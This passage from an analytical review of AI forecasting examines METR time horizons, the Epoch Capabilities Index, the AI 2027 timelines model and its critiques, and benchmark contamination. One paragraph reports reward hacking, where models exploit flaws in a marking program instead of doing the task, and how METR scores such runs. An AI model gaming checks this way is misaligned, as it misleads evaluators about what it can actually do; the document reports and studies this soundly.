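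The later models allow a rough test of these rates. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 13 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. A doubling time of 131 days predicts 22 hours, and 89 days predicts 44. Astra's reported figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, is closest to the fastest rate. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks and relies on a second-hand figure, but that figure is about three times what the seven-month trend predicts.

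In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes another forecast that was too low. In January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case the recent speed-up was real. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, because so few tasks are that long, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

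Some people who accept the faster rate expect it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at practice tasks. Companies had been raising their spending on this from a low base, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so no slowdown has shown up yet.

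### What a horizon says about reliability

Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. How low the bar is depends on how hard the work is to check. A system that finds a valid proof half the time is very useful if a computer can verify the proofs. Marcus's objection is fair for most office work, where the 80% horizon is the better guide.

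The original paper found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For some models the gap is wider. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two numbers are enough to recover β. Going from 50% to 80% raises the log-odds from 0 to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and 27 minutes is log2(289/27), or 3.42, halvings below 289. So:

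β = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

The slope is shallow, since halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. A model that succeeds at 50% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 60% of tasks half as long.

Toby Ord suggested a simpler picture in 2025. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

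p = 2^(−t/289)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 289 × log2(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. The measured figure was less than a third of that, so Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate implies. It also does better on long tasks than that rate implies. For a 16-hour task, the half-life model gives a 10% chance of success, while METR's curve gives about 33%.

This is probably because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The failure rate could still be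 constant within each task, and averaging over easy and hard tasks would then produce a flatter curve than that of any single task.

Running the model again therefore won't often fix a failed task. Users can trust the model with jobs they have learned it handles, even long ones, but they can expect about one in five unfamiliar half-hour jobs to fail, and will have to find out which ones did.

The size of the gap also depends on METR's choice of tasks. On Time Horizon 1.1, the same model has an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, about half what a constant failure rate would give, and β rises to 0.54. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a February 2026 reanalysis in which Jonas Moss estimated that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude.

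METR can't reliably measure time horizons at standards as high as 99%. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the answer, so it doesn't publish 99% horizons. From Opus 4.5's older figures, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are alike. That's plausible for the long run, but the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates for months. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost two and a half times while the 80% horizon grew by less than half.

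### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR's formula treats the step from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks as equally hard as the step from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using METR's public data and found the first step much easier.

They tried two alternatives. One replaces log2(t) in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. The other also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and accounts for the tendency of related tasks, and repeated runs on one task, to succeed or fail together. To compare these with METR's approach, they fitted each version on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had covered every family. Both alternatives predicted better on all 12 of their measures.

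The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3. A model could therefore extend its horizon from 4 minutes to 15 while improving very little.

This changes some estimates substantially, in a few cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. Nearly all the affected estimates are for GPT-4-era models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three methods give almost the same results, so the correction lends little support to the view that the latest horizons are inflated. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the observed exponential growth. Their own estimates of each model's underlying ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore represent ability on these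 tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis rejects the idea of measuring the speed of AI progress at all. He argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI ability, so benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much.

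The flat stretch is a good example of his problem. The ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian propose don't solve it, because one unit on their scale is a fixed change in the odds of success on METR's tasks, which may not be a fixed change in what AI can do in the world. But Lewis's argument counts equally against sceptics who say progress is slowing, and it doesn't undermine narrower forecasts. Someone forecasting when AI will complete month-long software projects needs some reason to think the doublings will continue, but the doublings don't all have to be equally hard.

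### Running out of long tasks

The evidence for the longest time horizons is thin. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that METR thinks would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier version. People have been timed on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If those estimates are 50% too high, the strongest models' horizons are also too high, and repeating the AI runs would not reveal the error.

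The shortage of tasks also widens the error bars. When a model succeeds on most of the available tasks, a few results determine where its success curve crosses 50%. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about five to 61 hours, which is too wide to tell whether the model was slightly better than Opus 4.5 or more than ten times better.

METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the marking program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the score. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, depended so much on how METR treated cheating that it gave three values and said the figures were not robust. No choice is neutral, because counting a cheat as a failure assumes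 that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR responded to the shortage of tasks in November with a new assessment that uses longer ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI may not stay the same beyond the present range. If difficulty again rises little with task length, this time between one week and one month, measured horizons would leap without much change in ability. A steep rise in difficulty would make progress appear to stall.

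### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR has never claimed that its tasks represent work in general. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the original paper, said that the best agents of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. In the paper, agents performed much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

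Witkin objects that people share the chart with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that inference. Its timings reflect how quickly a new hire or a freelancer could work, and a professional who knows the project would often be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that software cannot score. When METR had AI work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

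METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other domains, although the lengths of the horizons differed widely. But the time a task takes people doesn't always predict whether an AI will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relation between the two for tasks about understanding video. Mertens and colleagues, whose April 2026 study Nguyen and Fithian cite, found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relation is weak, a time horizon means little, even if the models are improving.

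The November assessment included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two such tests. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why these abilities lag behind coding.

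Using the companies' figures on their own work, Naam estimates 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because newcomers take longer than experts, by a factor that he says researchers had put at up to ten. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

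A constant gap wouldn't matter much to a forecast, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, which take a year and a half at METR's recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that help to test this. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's formula through those two points, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

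| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this reading, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not far from METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The table can't settle the dispute, because two points are a weak basis for a curve and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam and METR's defenders could both be right about the pace, at different levels of reliability.

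*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own", 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may also have delegated different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would reward those that took easy ones. Epoch instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, using the same family of statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

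expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results, then rescales C into index points. GPT-5 has 150 points and GPT-6 Astra has 167.

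The index also sped up in 2024. Epoch puts growth in the top score after April of that year at about 90% above the earlier rate, and *METR Time Horizons* likewise counts a rise of about twofold. Since late 2024 the pace has been fairly steady, at around 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This looks like one acceleration followed by a constant rate, which is different from progress that keeps getting faster. (Anthropic has an index of its own, which bears on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

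According to Naam, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in ECI among models that METR has measured. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months if ECI rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points. The agreement with METR's own estimates is only partly reassuring, because the five-point rule comes from METR's results and developers train on much the same skills that both measures test.

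Because the index doesn't use a human-time scale, Epoch can score a model that METR never tested, add harder benchmarks as models near the top score on old ones, and cover more than software, all without timing anybody on a 30-hour task. But the points have no outside meaning. Nobody can say what a 170-point model will be able to do without converting the score into something else, whereas a reader can picture a job that takes a week. Lewis's objection therefore applies even more strongly to the ECI. The index also inherits any flaws in the benchmarks it combines, and since computers mark most of those, it too fails to capture messy work.

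### How far ahead the line can go

METR fits an exponential because it described the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth hasn't slowed. METR also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. Moss went further and argued that METR's data fit several possible trajectories, which could match in the past and still diverge later.

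A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. The horizon would reach that length in about May 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in September 2029 if it doubled every 196 days. That 16-month difference is modest by the standards of the expert surveys. The larger uncertainties are whether the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate and whether a 2,000-hour horizon on tidy tasks would amount to a year of somebody's real work.

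A fitted trend can fail within months. In April 2026, researchers used data since 2019 to forecast the 50% horizon of models that must answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. They expected it to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September the same researchers tested Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of the trend. This forecast, like Cotra's, was too cautious, but extrapolating a trend can also overestimate progress.

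Extrapolating a trend works while its causes persist, and the chart contains no information about those causes. More computing power, more money and better training methods have lengthened the horizons so far. Any of these could run short, while help from AI itself could make the horizons grow faster. Forecasters who want to include such causes have to model them, with the horizon as one input.

A measured trend can be useful even without a predicted date. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observations that would make governments revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. On METR's chart, a two-week horizon is one doubling beyond Astra's, so AI could reach it early in 2027. But at OpenAI, agents were still failing on about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. A government that adopted this trigger would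 first have to decide which of these two kinds of work it covered and how often the AI must succeed.

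## Models that calculate an arrival date

Forecasters can account for the causes of progress by splitting the question into parts, estimating each one and calculating a date. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model of this kind in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. She asked when a developer could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

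Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used estimates from biology, which she called biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by every nervous system over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then projected how quickly cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would bring each amount within reach. Her median arrival date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

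The blogger Scott Alexander later blamed the failure of Cotra's model on one input, in a passage that a reader quotes under Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% rate multiplies what a given computer can achieve by 3.7, while a 200% rate multiplies it by 243. Her 30% figure came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition program.

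### From a time horizon to a date

Alexander also helped Kokotajlo and colleagues write *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman AI coder by March 2027. By mid-year its AI agents do most of its research and speed up its progress tenfold, and by December the agents are superintelligent.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind the coding date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist with no special expertise in AI, goes through the code and gives one of the fullest explanations of how the model works. The model estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which titotal describes as AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. That is somewhat harder to achieve than the automated coder in the group's later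 forecasts.

The simpler of the model's two versions has four main inputs:

- the current 80% time horizon, set at 15 minutes in early 2025;
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half;
- the growth curve, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9);
- the speed-up in research that comes from AI assistance along the way.

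Lifland set his threshold so high because he expected METR's tidy tasks to make the models look more capable than they are. For the growth curve, each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The program draws values for the uncertain inputs from ranges the forecasters chose, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a forecast in the form of a spread of dates.

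With a constant doubling time T₀, a horizon that starts at H₀ reaches this length after t months:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T₀)

On the superexponential curve, the first n doublings take T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. Rearranged, that gives:

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − 0.1·t/T₀)^6.58

The bracketed term reaches zero when t is ten times T₀, and the horizon becomes infinite. titotal applied the formula to 2030 with the model's own central values and got a complex number.

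The speed-up from AI assistance comes on top of either curve. In the code, the speed of algorithmic research rises from about 1.1 times its unassisted rate today to a higher multiple when the superhuman coder arrives. The program averages that multiple with 1, since better algorithms don't produce more chips. If the multiple rises exponentially to 5, progress that would take 28 months at the unassisted rate takes about 17. So even the "exponential" version of the model grows faster than an exponential.

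Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a longer version called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and extends the time horizon only as far as tasks of a few weeks. It then adds delays for abilities the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large and complex codebases. The forecasters estimated these delays by judgement, and their central values add up to 24.5 months, compared with about 18 months for the step that uses time horizons.

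### How much each assumption matters

A worked example shows which inputs determine the date. Going from 16 hours, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. The table gives the months needed to reach three thresholds, assuming no speed-up from AI assistance. The lowest threshold is close to Jurkovic's and the highest is Lifland's.

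| Horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (a month and a half) | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (one year) | 49 | 28 | 21 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 72 | 41 | 26 |

Raising the threshold from one year to ten delays the predicted arrival by 23 months at the slow constant rate, but by only five or six months on the shrinking schedule. Anyone who accepts the shrinking schedule therefore has little reason to argue about what a superhuman coder needs, because the answer barely changes the date.

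The starting point also matters less when doubling times shrink. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and the infinite series adds up to 4/0.1, or 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whatever its initial value. A model with a horizon of one second would need 91 months to reach 2,000 hours at a steady four-month doubling time, but 36 months on the shrinking schedule.

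The arrival date depends much more on the 10% figure. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the one-year threshold is 24 months away and the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. At 15%, those times fall to 18 and 27 months.

### titotal's critique

titotal published the critique in June 2025 and made the same point with an extreme case. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A curve that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts, but it needs strong evidence or a strong argument behind it.

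The main argument was that long tasks differ less than short ones do. Going from one-week to one-year tasks might take about half as much improvement as going from one hour to one week, because a year-long project needs few skills that a week-long one doesn't. titotal doubts this, arguing that an amateur with tutorials can get through a week-long job, but a year-long one needs someone with years of experience. Language models also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither side had measurements, so both relied on intuition for a quantity that can change the forecast date by years.

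METR's data also did not show which curve was right. titotal fitted two different superexponential formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then available, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The full model had at least nine adjustable numbers. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story, and they put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

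Several inputs, including the starting horizon and the 10% reduction, had no uncertainty attached. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Matching his estimate would require the final speed-up, on reaching a superhuman coder, to be a factor of only about 1.17.

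In the "benchmarks and gaps" version, Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code contained no such curve and instead used dates each forecaster had chosen. A chart members of the team shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model.

### The authors' reply

Lifland answered the same day, for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the chart misrepresented the model, withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve, promised to explain the RE-Bench step properly and paid titotal a $500 reward. He still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. A reader who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted everything else would still get more than a 10% chance of it.

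He had also revised the model just before the critique appeared. The new version put a range on the 10% figure and usually delayed the superexponential growth until horizons were longer. He thought the argument for it was stronger there, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one day to ten. The model's two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

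Lifland and titotal still disagreed about what a model is for. Lifland wants to include every factor that matters and guess where data are missing, and he called the result the "least bad" timelines model available. titotal wants a model to have either solid reasoning or a good match with past data before anyone relies on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. Another response, *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, accepts much of the critique but argues that imperfect models can still be useful.

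Ben West asked in the comments what better model people should base their decisions on. Gregory Lewis replied that they should use many models, including some in which progress stalls, and give *AI 2027*'s model very little weight. titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but said such plans are hard to choose without at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. He is right, but a rough idea doesn't require a simulation with nine parameters.

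### Mode, median and the date in the story

The year 2027 was the date in the group's 2025 scenario and the mode (the most likely year) of Kokotajlo's forecast, though readers often treat it as the group's prediction. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. Other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, with roughly a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

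The mode usually comes before the median in these forecasts, because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the rest over later decades. The mode is then 2027 and the median is 2029. If 2027 ends without AI arriving, the most likely year has passed, but the forecaster has not been badly wrong, having given only a 30% chance of arrival by then.

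The confusion continued in The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), which reported that the group had brought its timeline forward by five months. That figure came from a comparison with the scenario, which had AI speeding up research by the same amount five months later than it actually did. Lifland's median had moved by about three years.

### The revisions up to August 2026

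In 2025 the group moved its central dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. The milestones also changed, so the dates in this table are not all comparable.

| When | Milestone | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 | *Introducing AI 2027* |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's revised model) | 2029 or 2030 | titotal |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 | AI Futures Project |
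| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all authors) | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

On December 31, 2025, the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. It is based on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The model calculates when AI will automate coding, when it will match people's "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and how fast progress will then become. It uses METR's time horizons to set the amount of effective compute that an automated coder needs.

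The AI Futures Project's later dates caused enough confusion that it published a separate clarification in January. Greenblatt also lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite possible and hadn't seen it.

Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder then moved more than a year earlier in one quarter. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because METR's new tasks and newly tested models showed faster growth. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons grow at a constant exponential rate from that model's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time makes the date about 18 months earlier, and the lower threshold makes it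 another six months earlier.

In August the group said that using time horizons this way had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder required, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. titotal had made similar complaints a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

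The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The calculation is easier to follow than the old one, but the result still depends on inputs that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 and, after an adjustment, a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives mid-2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, 1.04, combined with his doubling time, gives the spring of 2030.

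All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. The post acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

### How the scenario has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on average. Company revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up of research from AI was at only 17%. Critics noticed that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average, and that the research speed-up, the figure most important to the story, was furthest behind.

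By August the overall pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures Lifland and colleagues counted and how they combined them. At a pace of 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, about automated coding, had been very accurate. They thought the section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had not brought its AI projects together under the state. Their worst error was on how much the public would care about AI, although they suspected the survey they had chosen was a poor measure. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%.

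Naam gives the scenario a much worse grade. Its chart, which uses a scale like METR's, predicted that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months. He finds that this overstates the length of real research tasks at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. He credits the authors with warning that benchmark times and real working times could differ greatly. The group's grading omits this gap because it compares the scenario mostly with benchmarks, spending and revenue.

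### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast on November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and said they had hurried it out because of the urgency. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

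They then tried several ways of calculating when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research its models handle | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
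| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives a date in 2027 if AI software can keep improving itself without more chips. It settled on 2027 for the SAR and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

The group got the February date by taking its existing simulated futures and discarding all those in which the speed-up was too small. Those left were the extreme cases of a model that had just failed a test. Filtering is a sound way to learn from new data if the model is right about how the parts fit together, but the group says its model was wrong somewhere and that it could not firmly establish where. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again.

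The methods in the table also overlap heavily, since each relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures about itself, or both. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, as Mother Jones reported. The five answers fall within 18 months of each other, but this mostly shows that different formulas give similar answers when given the same input. The agreement would be impressive if it came from five separate bodies of evidence.

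The most direct sceptical reply came twelve days later from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now argues that they concern only the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an automated AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may depend on data from other fields, which an AI company can't produce by improving its own software. METR's report contains no evidence on this, so it gives those people little reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

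Tadepalli also thinks the 1.7 figure is too high. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, and he calculates that growth at twice the usual rate would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. To attribute most of the acceleration to AI, he had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. Such a company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds very hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI, so the real figure could be well above 1.3 and still far below seven.

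If Tadepalli is right about the input, the filter has kept the wrong futures, and the August forecasts are a better guide than the November ones.

### What the swings say about the model

The group's revisions can be read as a response to changing evidence. A forecaster who never changed a date while the evidence changed would be worse than one who changed it often. The group gave reasons for each revision and moved its dates both earlier and later. Todd found that recent progress surprised most other forecasters too.

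METR's figures partly support that reading. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 115 minutes a year later, before any speed-up from AI assistance, and the constant 4.5-month doubling time predicts 95. Opus 4.6 reached only 70 minutes, so both curves rose too fast. About two months later, Mythos Preview reached roughly four hours, well above both curves. A forecaster who followed the data closely would have moved their forecast later and then earlier, as the group did.

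But a model that follows each new result this closely adds little information beyond those results. One reader of the February grading asked how volatile the estimates were, and whether a big swing could happen with little warning. One had happened by November, when the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario in February was ahead of it and Lifland's median had moved by about three years, largely because of one report. The forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's output. In 2025 Lifland's personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while his model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

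The revisions were mostly reasonable, but they are poor evidence that the model can predict anything. If November's result holds, someone who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 20% chance in August has earned more than five times as much credit as a model that gave it less than 4%. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such influential models as rigorously as they test climate and economic models, by challenging their main assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes.

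Some of that comparison can happen soon, because the filtered model's median is February 2027 and most of the simpler methods give dates before the end of that year. The company might not announce that it would rather do without its human researchers, but it would have trouble hiding this for long.

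## What benchmark scores show about ability

Much of the data behind these forecasts comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and near-perfect scores on two benchmarks designed to be very hard for AI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra could do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

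The dispute is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability its designers claim. Someone who has memorised last year's answers can get full marks in a mathematics exam without being good at mathematics. Sceptics suspect that language models do something similar on a huge scale. Their opponents reply that models also do well on previously unpublished problems, which memory alone can't explain.

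### How a score can mislead

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may already have seen a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a likely case in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but the models did worse on it. The 2024 exam had been online for longer, so the models had probably seen more of it in training. However, an exam that is easier for students could still be harder for a model, so these results don't prove contamination.

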